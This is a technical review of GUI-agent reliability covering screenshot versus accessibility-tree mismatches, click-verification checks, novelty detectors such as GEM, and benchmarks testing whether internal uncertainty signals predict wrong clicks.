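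The models had to say whether each of the 114 confirmed ghosts was visible. Given both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes on 99%, InternVL3-8B on 94% and OS-Atlas-7B on 75%. Some of these errors came from poor visual recognition, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered no only 45% of the time from the screenshot alone. Qwen3-VL-30B answered yes on just 19%, even though it was among the worst models on edited text and stale values. A more capable model may therefore improve on one kind of mismatch and not on another. GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the study, and the results may not hold for its successors.

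Li and colleagues trained an image model to estimate whether an entry is invalid from a screenshot with that entry's box marked. The model found 82.0% of the invalid entries, and 83.3% of the entries it flagged were invalid. A gate that stopped the agent at any invalid entry would stop it on more than a third of these screens, so the gate would work better if it checked only the element the agent is about to use.

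An agent should stop at some elements that appear in the accessibility tree but not on the screen, even in a familiar app. *Too Much Accessibility is Harmful!* (Mehralian, Salehnamadi and colleagues, 2022) describes Android elements that assistive software can reach but ordinary users can't, and links them to security problems and broken workflows.

### How the agent clicks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's wrong beliefs about an interface lead to wrong actions in AndroidWorld, an emulated phone with ordinary apps, and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. They gave each model a screenshot and a numbered list of elements, and asked it to tap the element with a given label. To create a conflict, they swapped the text of the target and another element in the list, leaving the screenshot and all positions correct.

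On 80% to 100% of probes, three open general-purpose models then chose the element that the list named. The swap raised their error rate from at most 5% to at least 91%. When the researchers carried out 36 of the wrong taps on the emulated phone, 25 opened a different page than the correct tap did.

How the agent names its target makes a large difference. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on the same 256 phone probes with four answer formats. For the last column, the researchers added a ghost entry to the list and asked the model to act on its label.

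| Answer format | Error, no conflict | Followed the tree, swapped text | Error, swapped text | Acted on a ghost entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Element ID | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Number in the list | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Text label | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that answers with a list number has to find its target in the list, where the text is wrong, while one that answers with coordinates can find it in the screenshot. But this model was bad at giving coordinates even without a conflict, so its total error under conflict was still 50%.

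UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, two models built to click by coordinates, followed the tree on 2% to 7% of probes. OS-Atlas-7B, which answered with list numbers, followed it on 96% to 97%. All three were built from the same base model, so the answer format probably explains much of the difference, though their training also differed.

Using coordinates did not stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from acting on the ghost entries. It clicked where 84% of them were supposed to be, which it could do only because it still received the list. An agent that gets only a screenshot can't make this mistake, but it also has nothing to compare the screenshot with.

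GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped without a gate. On 120 web-text conflicts, it clicked wrongly in 65% of the cases where its stated belief followed the tree and in 26% of those where its belief followed the screen. In the rest, about 63 of the 120, it answered that it had not found the target. Stopping was sensible in those cases because the list was wrong.

### After one wrong click

An agent might notice its mistake on the next screen and undo it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 62 short MiniWoB++ tasks per model, swapping the text only at the first step and keeping everything correct after that.

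The three models solved 77% to 86% of the tasks without a swap and 21% to 29% with one. When they followed the wrong text, they recovered 41% to 63% of the time on tasks that needed one click, but at most 3% of the time on tasks that needed two or more.

The tasks may explain part of this. In 30 of the 62, the agent had to press buttons in a set order, so it may have been unable to recover from a wrong first press. In the photo editor, by contrast, an undo command is available until the user closes the file. Still, these results are a reason to run the check before the click rather than rely on the agent to correct mistakes afterwards.

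### Four remedies on the same clicks

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of handling conflicts, on the same MiniWoB++ clicks and the same four open models:

- No remedy.
- A prompt that tells the model to trust the screenshot over the tree.
- A refusing check. It crops the screenshot around the chosen element, asks the model whether the crop shows the target, and blocks the click if the answer is no.
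- A re-grounding check. It asks the same question, but after a no it looks through the other on-screen elements for one whose picture does show the target, and clicks that.

The table gives the range across the four models. A blocked click counts as an error because the task isn't done.

| Remedy | Extra queries per action | Followed swapped text | Error, swapped text | Followed ghost entry | Error, ghost entry |
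|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.69–0.95 | 0.76–0.99 |
| Prompt | 0 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.63–0.95 | 0.73–0.99 |
| Refusing check | 1 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79–0.99 |
| Re-grounding check | 1.8–2.0 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.56–0.75 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.46–0.66 |

The prompt had almost no effect here, although a similar one had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap on questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, because a model that must reply with a list number has to go back to the wrong text. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different models, and GPT-5.4 may be better at following the prompt.

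The refusing check blocked 59% to 77% of the clicks with swapped text, so most of the errors left in its row are safe stops rather than wrong clicks. If a person is available to take over, this result is much better than it looks from the figures of 0.96 to 1.00.

The check also blocks good clicks. When there was no conflict, it wrongly blocked 6% to 10% of clicks on the web tasks and up to 48% for one model on AndroidWorld's crowded screens. If 10 of every 1,000 clicks involved a conflict, and the check blocked 7 of those and 8% of the others, 79 of the 86 blocked clicks would be false alarms. At a false-refusal rate near 48%, it would block about 475 good clicks.

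Only the re-grounding check increased the number of tasks completed. On the web tasks, it kept the error rate on ordinary clicks within 4 points of the rate without a remedy, but more than half of the clicks with swapped text still went wrong. On AndroidWorld it was less effective and needed more queries, at 3.3 to 5.5 extra per action. With it, the models still followed the swapped text on 55% to 77% of probes there, compared with 14% to 36% under the refusing check.

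This suggests choosing the check by how much harm a wrong click would do. A second search makes sense before opening a menu, since it takes little time and a wrong result does little harm. Before deleting a layer, the check that refuses to click is the better choice because it prevents more wrong clicks, and the user can answer a question if it refuses.

Both checks take the element's position from the tree, so neither would help if the positions were wrong, as they were in some of the trees that Liu, Xie and colleagues collected. Both also require a query on every action, even when the screen and the tree agree. A program that first compared the visible text with the tree could avoid most of those queries, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

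### When there is nothing to compare

Disagreement between the screen and the accessibility tree is evidence that the tree's description is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the program is new. The stale tickers came from live websites that a model may well have seen many times in training. The clinic's new booking program, with its four properly named buttons, would not be flagged. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how familiar the software was, so their results can't show whether mismatches are more common in unfamiliar programs.

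Comparing the screen with the tree also requires information from both, and the tree sometimes lacks it. The photo editor's three original icons have no names, so the tree has no text that could conflict with the picture, and the custom-drawn merge icon has no entry at all. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (2024) describes a graph that fills half a page but appears in the tree as a single undescribed web view. Missing descriptions are also common in the Android apps that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich audited.

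Even a wrong name may be hard to catch on an icon. If the developer had named the delete icon "Hide layer", an agent could catch the mistake only if it knew that a square with a slash means delete, and it wouldn't know that if the icon were unfamiliar. The labels in the click tests were words, which a model can read even in an unfamiliar program.

Many agents can't compare the screen with the accessibility tree because they use only one kind of data. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source agents in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* and found that 58% use only screenshots, 15% use only structured data such as the DOM, and 27% combine the two. They confirmed 335 failures in the software that connects these agents to the screen, and traced 26.3% of them to evidence about the interface that was missing, wrong, stale or incomplete.

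Comparing words with words would also miss some of those failures. In one, the agent shrank its own window to a small transparent panel and then tried to press "send" in a messaging app. The screenshot showed the button in the right place with the right label, but the panel was on top of it and received the click. To catch this, a gate would have to query the operating system for the frontmost window at the click location.

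## Detection benchmarks: recognising screens unlike the training data

A program can have perfect accessibility data and still be new to the agent, like the clinic's booking program with its four properly named buttons. To recognise that it is new, a detector has to compare the screen with the agent's training data. In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built such a detector and tested it on eight collections of phone, computer and web screens. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

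The detector should stop the agent and alert the user when the user asks for something the agent's device can't do, or when the agent encounters an app released after its training.

### From a screenshot to a distance

GEM, short for Gaussian embedding modeling, needs the agent's training set and access to the inside of the model. It has five steps:

1. Feed each training screenshot, together with its instruction, through the model's encoder, the part that turns an input into numbers. This gives one embedding, *e*, per example.
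2. Average all the embeddings to get their centre point, the centroid *c*.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from each embedding to the centroid, *d* = ‖*e* − *c*‖.
4. Describe those distances with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. Each curve, or component, has its own centre and spread (its standard deviation).
5. For a new screenshot and instruction, compute the distance in the same way. Accept the pair as familiar if the distance lies within a set number of spreads of some component's centre, and flag it otherwise.

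GEM uses several bell curves because the training distances bunch around several values. The mixture gives each distance the density

p(d) = π₁ N(d | μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_m N(d | μ_m, σ_m²)

where N is a bell curve, μ and σ are a component's centre and spread, and the weights π add up to 1.

Suppose the mixture has two equally weighted components, one centred at 10 with a spread of 1 and one centred at 20 with a spread of 2. With a width of two spreads, GEM accepts distances from 8 to 12 and from 16 to 24. It accepts a screen at distance 21 and flags one at distance 14. It also flags a screen at distance 5, which an ordinary cutoff would accept because it is close to the centroid. With a width of three spreads, the accepted ranges grow to 7–13 and 14–26, so GEM accepts the screen at 14, which is on the boundary.

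Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm, fits the curves by repeating two calculations until the fit stops improving. The first calculation works out how much of each distance belongs to each component. In the example, the second curve is about 17 times as high as the first at distance 14, so about 94% of that distance belongs to the second component. The algorithm then recalculates each component's centre, spread and weight from that component's share of the distances.

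More components always fit the training distances at least as well, so GEM chooses their number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra ones:

BIC(m) = −2 log L_m + m log k

Here L_m is the likelihood of the distances under a mixture with *m* components, and *k* is the number of training examples. GEM picks the *m* with the lowest value. The usual criterion adds a penalty of log *k* for every free parameter, and each component has three (a centre, a spread and a weight). This formula adds log *k* only once per component. With 13,919 training screens, a new component has to raise the log-likelihood by only 4.8 instead of 14.3, so the formula tends to choose too many components. This probably matters little, because Wu and colleagues found that raising the maximum number beyond a certain point hardly changed the results.

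The width matters more. If the distances follow the mixture, a width of three spreads flags at most 3 in 1,000 familiar screens, and a width of two flags at most 46. Wu and colleagues tried widths from one to five. A width of two gave the highest accuracy on every platform, but they used three for their main results, so those results were not tuned to the best width.

### The set-up and the baselines

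Wu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a collection of recorded phone tasks in more than 70 Android apps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built AITZ in *Android in the Zoo* (2024) and randomly divided its recordings into 13,919 training screens and 4,724 test screens, so the test screens come from the same source as the training screens.

For each test, the GEM team combined the 4,724 AITZ test screens with one other collection. They counted every AITZ screen as familiar and every other screen as unfamiliar. They also tested five older detection methods:

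- Last-layer distance measures how far an input lies from the training centroid in the model's final layer.
- Best-layer distance does the same in whichever layer worked best on a validation set.
- The TV score measures how far an input's path through the layers strays from the paths of the training inputs.
- Top-k confidence is the probability of the model's most likely answer.
- Output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over several candidate answers.

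Each cell gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar from familiar screens, followed by the FPR95.

| Baseline | Phone | Computer | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-layer distance | 0.76, 48.92% | 0.90, 45.60% | 0.90, 31.75% |
| Last-layer distance | 0.51, 76.48% | 0.64, 68.73% | 0.68, 74.58% |
| TV score | 0.54, 98.02% | 0.60, 85.37% | 0.60, 89.48% |
| Top-k confidence | 0.67, 85.10% | 0.58, 93.59% | 0.57, 94.41% |
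| Output entropy | 0.67, 92.69% | 0.58, 86.22% | 0.57, 86.73% |

Even the best baseline missed between a third and a half of the unfamiliar screens. The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether a screen was unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of an agent's outputs, since a click command looks much the same whatever is on the screen.

The AUROC depended heavily on the choice of layer. Across Qwen2-VL-7B's 28 layers, it usually rose with depth, then fell, and rose again in the last two. The ninth layer was best for four of the eight collections. A builder would need examples of unfamiliar screens to find the best layer, whereas GEM always uses the encoder.

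GEM also added only 0.18 hours to 3.63 hours of training (4.9%). It added 0.05 seconds to a test time of 0.77 seconds (6.5%), so an agent could run it before every click.

### Accuracy and the size of the test sets

GEM's accuracy was 100% on five of the eight collections. Across all eight, it averaged 23.70 points above the best baseline for each collection. The "never flags" column in the table gives the accuracy of a detector that accepts everything. That column, the last column and most of the collection sizes were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

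| Unfamiliar collection | Screens | Best baseline | Never flags | GEM | Unfamiliar screens GEM accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl (phone) | 8,444 | 78.20% | 35.9% | 99.39% | 1% |
| OS-Kairos (phone) | 854 | 77.36% | 84.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Meta-GUI (phone) | 1,923 | 76.59% | 71.1% | 100% | 0% |
| ScreenSpot, phone part | 502 | 65.54% | 90.4% | 100% | 0% |
| OmniAct, desktop part | 1,491 | 91.15% | 76.0% | 89.53% | 44% |
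| ScreenSpot, desktop part | 334 | 46.54% | 93.4% | 96.86% | 48% |
| OmniAct, web part | 530 | 86.03% | 89.9% | 100% | 0% |
| ScreenSpot, web part | 436 | 74.77% | 91.6% | 100% | 0% |

AndroidControl is an example of how the last column is calculated. GEM accepted all 4,724 AITZ screens, and these made up 98.33% of everything it accepted (its precision), so it also accepted about 80 AndroidControl screens. *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, reports that AndroidControl's full test set has 8,444 steps, so those 80 are about 1%. Test set sizes of 4,724 and 8,444 also reproduce GEM's published accuracy.

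Accuracy is a misleading measure here because AITZ is much larger than most of the other collections. On ScreenSpot's desktop part, a detector that never flags anything would be right 93.4% of the time. The best baseline was less accurate than this detector on five of the eight collections. One reason is that the baselines used a cutoff that gives both classes equal weight, regardless of their sizes. GEM's average lead shrinks from 23.70 points to about 11 if it is compared with the better of the best baseline and the detector that never flags.

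The published precision and recall figures are not comparable between baselines either. Top-k confidence and output entropy have identical accuracy on every collection, but on OS-Kairos, top-k confidence has a precision of 26.04% and output entropy 93.05%. Both sets of figures describe the same decisions, but the positive class is "unfamiliar" in one and "familiar" in the other.

GEM is still far ahead of the baselines on phone and web screens, but its lead on computer screens is small. It wrongly accepted about 44% of unfamiliar computer screens, compared with 45.60% for the best baseline at its 95% threshold, though GEM also accepted practically all of the familiar screens.

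### Which differences the detector may be picking up

The agent had trained on Android phones, yet GEM accepted nearly half of the desktop screens and only 1% of the Android screens from AndroidControl. A score that measured how unfamiliar an interface is would accept more of the Android screens than the desktop ones.

GEM uses only the distance from the centroid, not the direction, which could explain why it accepted desktop screens. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, the centroid was at (0, 0), and all the training screens lay near (10, 0) and (−10, 0). GEM would accept a desktop screen at (0, 10) because it is also 10 from the centroid, even though it is about 14 from the nearest training screen. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest training screen would flag it. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, so this can happen in far more directions.

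The near-perfect results on phones may have more to do with how each team recorded its data than with the apps. AITZ's recordings come from a larger dataset whose annotators used Android emulators running four versions of the system, according to *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024). Li, Bishop and colleagues recorded AndroidControl on physical Google Pixel phones, as described in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024). The screenshots could therefore differ in size and system design even when they show the same app.

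The collections' instructions differ too, and GEM embeds them along with the screenshot. Many of AITZ's shopping tasks follow templates, such as adding an item to the cart on a named site. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) describes AndroidControl's instructions as quite wordy, and some of the OS-Kairos apps are in Chinese. Wording or language alone might be enough to tell the collections apart.

Some of the "unfamiliar" apps are probably not new to the agent. AITZ has a subset of tasks in Google's apps, and AndroidControl also includes Google apps such as Settings, Gmail and Maps. Wu and colleagues give Amazon as an example of an app that AITZ lacks. However, AITZ's shopping tasks were sampled evenly across shops, and Amazon was one of the main shops in the parent dataset. The agent had therefore probably seen Amazon, although some of those tasks may have used its website rather than its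 app.

If GEM was detecting the recording method, it would be a poor way to decide when an agent should stop. An agent trained on AITZ and installed on a Pixel phone might stop at 99 of every 100 steps, including steps in Settings.

"Training data" also has a narrow meaning in these tests. GEM compares a screen with AITZ, the last dataset the model trained on, not with the images and text that Qwen2-VL-7B learned from earlier. A screen can therefore differ greatly from AITZ and still resemble that earlier data.

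### Changing the encoder

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with nine models. The first row of the table is for a detector that accepts everything, and is calculated from the sizes above.

| Model | Phone | Computer | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 28.7% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.78% | 89.97% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 98.64% | 88.41% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 97.94% | 83.22% | 98.28% |
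| OS-Atlas-7B (Base and Pro) | 33.08% | 74.29% | 83.02% |
| BLIP with BERT | 30.04% | 77.81% | 88.38% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.83% | 72.44% | 83.11% |

With OS-Atlas, accuracy on phones fell to 33.08%, and the detector accepted about 94% of the phone screens labelled unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues explain that OS-Atlas had already been trained on most of the phone collections. If so, the detector correctly accepted those screens, and the low accuracy reflects labels that were wrong for this model.

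That explanation doesn't cover the other results. With OS-Atlas, the detector also accepted almost every web page. With LLaVA-1.5, a general model, it accepted nearly everything on all three platforms, which the GEM team attributes to the model's coarse handling of images. The team calls accuracies of 72% to 88% on computer and web screens respectable, but a detector that accepted every screen would get 72% and 83%.

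Outsiders can't obtain a closed commercial agent's embeddings, but someone building a gate for one could run general-purpose image and text models such as BLIP and BERT alongside it. On phones, this pair did little better than accepting everything. A small Qwen model would probably work better, but its distances would measure how far a screen is from some public collection in Qwen's embedding space, which may have little to do with what the commercial agent has learned.

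### Distance and mistakes

The GEM tests measure how well the detector identifies which collection a screen came from, not whether the agent's next action was right. In the paper's only result connecting the two, Wu and colleagues found that within AITZ the agent's actions tended to be right more often when the input lay farther from the centroid. Accuracy dipped slightly at middle distances and rose sharply at the largest ones.

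Their explanation is that inputs far from the centre are harder to confuse with others, so the model learns them more distinctly. Within AITZ, a gate triggered by the largest distances would stop the agent where it was most reliable. The result may not extend to screens from other collections, which the agent never trained on. Still, it is a reason not to treat a large distance as a sign that a screen is difficult for the agent.

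### Handing flagged steps to a stronger model

An agent can continue after a flag by passing the step to another model. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues had GEM check each step in a mixture of AITZ and OS-Kairos, and sent the flagged steps to GPT-4o, a much larger model running in the cloud. The table shows the share of steps on which the system chose the right action.

| System | Right actions |
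|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B without training on AITZ | 26.94% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B trained on AITZ | 49.38% |
| The same, with flagged steps sent to GPT-4o | 58.78% |

This kind of gate is attractive because a false alarm adds one query and doesn't interrupt the user. But the experiment is weak evidence that GEM can find the steps that need help. GEM separated AITZ from OS-Kairos perfectly in the earlier test. If it did so here too, the system simply sent every OS-Kairos step to GPT-4o and kept every AITZ step.

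The size of the gain also depends on the mixture. If the proportions were the same as in the detection test, OS-Kairos would supply about 15% of the steps, and GPT-4o would have to beat the small model by about 61 points on them to raise the total by 9.40 points. If OS-Kairos supplied half the steps, GPT-4o would need a lead of about 19 points.

The comparison has no row for GPT-4o working alone. If GPT-4o would also have done better on the AITZ steps, sending it everything would have scored higher than using the gate, and the gate's only benefit would be fewer calls to an expensive model. A second useful comparison would send GPT-4o as many steps as the gate does, but choose them at random.

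Hand-over also relies on the stronger model being better at interpreting the screen. In the photo editor, GPT-4o would receive the same three icons and might also misread the slashed square as "hide".

### Measuring surprise after an action

There seems to be no independent replication of GEM so far. Later work has mostly taken up other signals. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, describe a score that needs no training data. Before an action, the model predicts a description of the next screen. After the action, it describes the screen that actually appeared. The score is the gap between the two sets of word probabilities, P and Q, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

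JS = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) ÷ M(w)], where M(w) = ½[P(w) + Q(w)]

The score is 0 when the prediction exactly matches the next screen and 1 when the two have no words in common. Suppose the agent in the photo editor clicks the slashed square and gives "hidden" a probability of 0.9 and "deleted" 0.1, but the next screen reverses those probabilities. The average, M, is 0.5 for both words, so the score is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53. That is a large surprise, but the agent can measure it only after deleting the boat.

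The full method adds a term for probability spread over unlikely words and sums the scores for each app. When an app's total passes a threshold, the system looks up the app's documentation, source code and past recordings, and writes a short card on how the app works. Summing suits a cautious agent, which could open a few harmless menus to accumulate a score before doing anything it can't undo.

With the cards, GPT-5 solved 103 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, up from 98 without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 76 to 83, while Grok 4 Fast fell from 71 to 70. These results measure how much the cards help, but they don't show that the score picks out the apps the agent knows least.

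*ScreenSearch* (2026), which describes a system for exploring unknown programs, warns that novelty alone can reward superficial visual change, and pairs it with a measure of how ambiguous a screen is. Testing on another dataset is still the usual practice, however. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) trains an agent on AITZ and AndroidControl together and uses 160 recordings from a third Android collection, GUI-Odyssey, as its out-of-distribution test. Those recordings differ from the training data in their apps, the length of their tasks, and how often the tasks move between apps.

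### A test in which only the app is new

To find out whether GEM recognises new apps, researchers would have to keep the platform and the recording method the same and change only the app. AndroidControl's own division of its test recordings allows this, with 721 in the familiar group and 631 in unseen apps. All of them come from the same kind of phone, the same recording software and the same group of 20 annotators. The test would go like this:

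1. Train an open model on AndroidControl's 13,604 training recordings and fit GEM to the same recordings.
2. Score the 3,858 steps from the familiar group, after removing five recordings that *GUI-JEPA* found in both groups, and the 3,475 steps in unseen apps.
3. Calculate the AUROC for separating the two groups. GEM only answers yes or no, so the score could be the number of spreads between a screen's distance and the nearest component's centre.
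4. Mark each of the agent's actions right or wrong, and calculate a second AUROC for picking out the wrong ones.

If GEM mainly detects the recording method, the first AUROC should be close to 0.5. That AUROC could be compared directly with the 0.502 obtained from missing descriptions on the same division of apps. Step 4 would also allow a comparison with the scores for predicting mistakes benchmarked in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

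Some differences between the two groups would remain. The familiar group covers 35 categories of app and the unseen group only 12, and the unseen group's screens have fewer elements (185 against 222 on average). Choosing steps from the same categories and with similar numbers of elements would remove most of these differences. The instructions are also a problem, because Li and colleagues asked annotators to name the app in each task, so GEM could detect a new app from its name without using the screenshot. Using AndroidControl's short instructions for each step, such as "set the hours to 6", would mostly remove the names. With only 64 unseen apps, the margin of error should come from resampling whole apps.

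Other collections allow complementary tests:

- *Android in the Wild* (2023), the parent of AITZ, has a division in which the training recordings use Android 10 to 12 and the test recordings use Android 13. If GEM flags Android 13 screens as often as new apps, it is reacting to the look of the operating system.
- *DigiData* (2025) sorts its test tasks into apps that appear in its training data, new apps of a known category, and apps of a category that the training data lacks. A sound novelty score should rise from each group to the next.
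- *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) uses a model whose last stage of training covered 12 AndroidWorld apps, and tests it on five others in the same emulator. It has only 48 test tasks, so it could detect only large effects.

Even a detector that passed all these tests would be useful as a gate only if agents make more mistakes in new apps. Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* with AnyAppBench, which varies the app while keeping the goal, emulator, available actions and success condition the same. One task, setting an alarm for 6 pm, is repeated in several clock apps. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 additions.

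Eleven agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the added apps. Tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote showed about the same drop as those from AndroidWorld, so memorised tasks are unlikely to be the cause of the drop. Agents may know the AndroidWorld apps from training, but those apps could also be easier to use.

If the drop is due to novelty, it is large enough to matter but too small for a novelty detector to make a good gate. With equal numbers of attempts in old and new apps, a detector that identified every new app perfectly would pick out the failures with an AUROC of about 0.56. A gate could help more with some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 29.0 points lower in the new apps on the tasks taken from AndroidWorld.

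Tran and colleagues also gave five of the agents a list of sub-goals that didn't refer to any app. This raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. Such a list contains the steps but not the locations of the buttons, so an agent that has detected a new app probably needs information about that particular app. Success rates also varied greatly between the new apps, with a standard deviation of typically 20 to 37 points, so knowing that an app is new is much less informative than knowing which app it is.

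## Benchmarks of whether internal signals predict wrong clicks

The GEM experiments mostly measure how well a detector recognises which collection a screen came from. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, by Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, presents ARGUS, a benchmark that tests whether 27 other scores are higher for wrong clicks than for right ones.

### The set-up

Each model receives a screenshot and an instruction and outputs one point, which is correct if it lies inside the target's box. The evaluation covers all 16 pairings of four open models with four tests. Two models are general-purpose (Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 72 billion parameters), and two are specialised for operating software (UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B). The tests are ScreenSpot-V2 (everyday screens), ScreenSpot-Pro (professional programs), OSWorld-G (desktop screens) and UI-Vision-EG (instructions that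 require more reasoning). Accuracy ranged from 15.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on UI-Vision-EG to 95.5% for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-V2.

Kumar and colleagues sort the 27 scores into seven families. Most use the model's output, such as the probabilities of the digits in a coordinate, the spread of repeated clicks, or the model's stated confidence. The "density and probe" family uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it computes an answer. This family includes both classifiers trained to detect problems and methods that measure distance from reference data.

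For methods that need fitting, the researchers used a random fifth of each test's clicks as calibration data and tested the methods on the rest. They repeated this with 50 random splits and averaged the results. Every AUROC below is the chance that a random wrong click scores above a random right one.

### Distance from reference data

The nearest thing in ARGUS to a novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance. GEM measures straight-line distance, which treats all directions alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the reference data vary in each direction:

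D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here *h* is the hidden state for the new click, μ is the average hidden state of the reference clicks, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions vary independently, D is the sum over all dimensions of (difference from the average ÷ standard deviation)².

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the training screens near (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and the desktop screen at (0, 10) were all about 10 from the centroid. Suppose the training screens have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. A training screen at (10, 0) then has D = (10 ÷ 10)² = 1, while the desktop screen has D = (10 ÷ 1)² = 100. This distance therefore distinguishes the desktop screen from the training screens, which GEM's distance does not.

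The signal did not usefully predict mistakes. Its AUROC averaged 0.48 across the 16 pairings, ranging from 0.386 to 0.581, and was below chance (0.5) in 12 of them.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, give a likely reason. D adds up every dimension, and most dimensions may have nothing to do with the question. When they tried to separate two similar collections of small photographs, only about 120 dimensions differed between the two, and the rest added noise. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a background group:

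relative distance = D(reference group) − D

In their version, the reference groups are the object classes the model was trained to recognize, and the background is all the training data combined. Kumar and colleagues mark the reference group with a plus sign, which suggests that in ARGUS it consists of the correct calibration clicks.

Suppose the horizontal coordinate differs between correct and wrong clicks, and the vertical coordinate reflects only how dark the screen is. Correct clicks centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. All calibration clicks together centre on (2, 0), with a variance of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically.

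| New click | D from right clicks | D from all clicks | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right click on a very dark screen, (0, 3) | 9 | 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong click on an ordinary screen, (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.05 | 6.2 |

The plain distance ranks the correct click as more suspicious than the wrong one because its screen is unusual. The relative distance ranks the two clicks correctly because the screen's darkness adds 9 to both distances and cancels out.

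The relative version did better than the plain one in all 16 pairings, with an average AUROC of 0.80. But at least in this example, the relative score does not reflect the one thing that was new about the screen. Computing it also requires a record of which past clicks were right. A builder who adopts it gets a score for errors but no longer has one for novelty.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

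SAPLMA is a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and one output between 0 and 1. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained it to judge from a language model's hidden state whether a statement is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a held-out sixth so that it could not simply learn the subject matter. ARGUS applies the same network to the hidden state behind a click.

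Semantic entropy probes are simpler classifiers. They take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and turn it into a probability. People often describe them as trained to predict correctness, but Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained theirs on something else. They had a language model answer each question ten times, grouped the answers by meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

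H = −Σ p log p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten mean the same thing, H is 0. The probe learns to predict, from the hidden state of a single answer, whether H would be high. Its training therefore needs no marked answers at all.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but clicks have to be grouped by location. When ARGUS computes semantic entropy directly, it groups clicks with a tolerance of 50 pixels. In the photo editor, suppose three of five clicks land on the hide icon and two on the delete icon. The entropy should be 0.67 (with natural logarithms), but the icons' centres are 36 pixels apart, so all five clicks fall into one group and the entropy is 0.

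Kumar and colleagues describe their own semantic entropy probe only as a logistic regression on the hidden state, so it is unclear whether they trained it on entropy or on right and wrong clicks. The probe performs almost the same as SAPLMA. The averages in this table are calculated from the published AUROCs.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC | Range | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | distance from reference clicks | 0.48 | 0.39–0.58 | 0 of 16 |
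| Relative Mahalanobis | difference between two distances | 0.80 | 0.68–0.86 | 1 of 16 |
| SAPLMA | trained classifier | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 | 7 of 16 |
| Semantic entropy probe | trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.72–0.88 | 5 of 16 |

A distance method did best in only one case, POINTS-GUI on OSWorld-G, where relative Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.820, against 0.805 for the semantic entropy probe and 0.800 for SAPLMA.

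### What an AUROC of 0.82 would do in a gate

If the scores of right and wrong clicks were normally distributed with equal spread, a gate with an AUROC of 0.82 that caught half of the wrong clicks would also fire on about 10% of the right ones. POINTS-GUI gets 34.1% of OSWorld-G wrong, so in 1,000 clicks the gate would catch about 170 mistakes and raise about 64 false alarms, which is a good trade. For an agent that gets only 2% of its clicks wrong, the same gate would raise about ten false alarms for every mistake it caught, as in the opening section's example.

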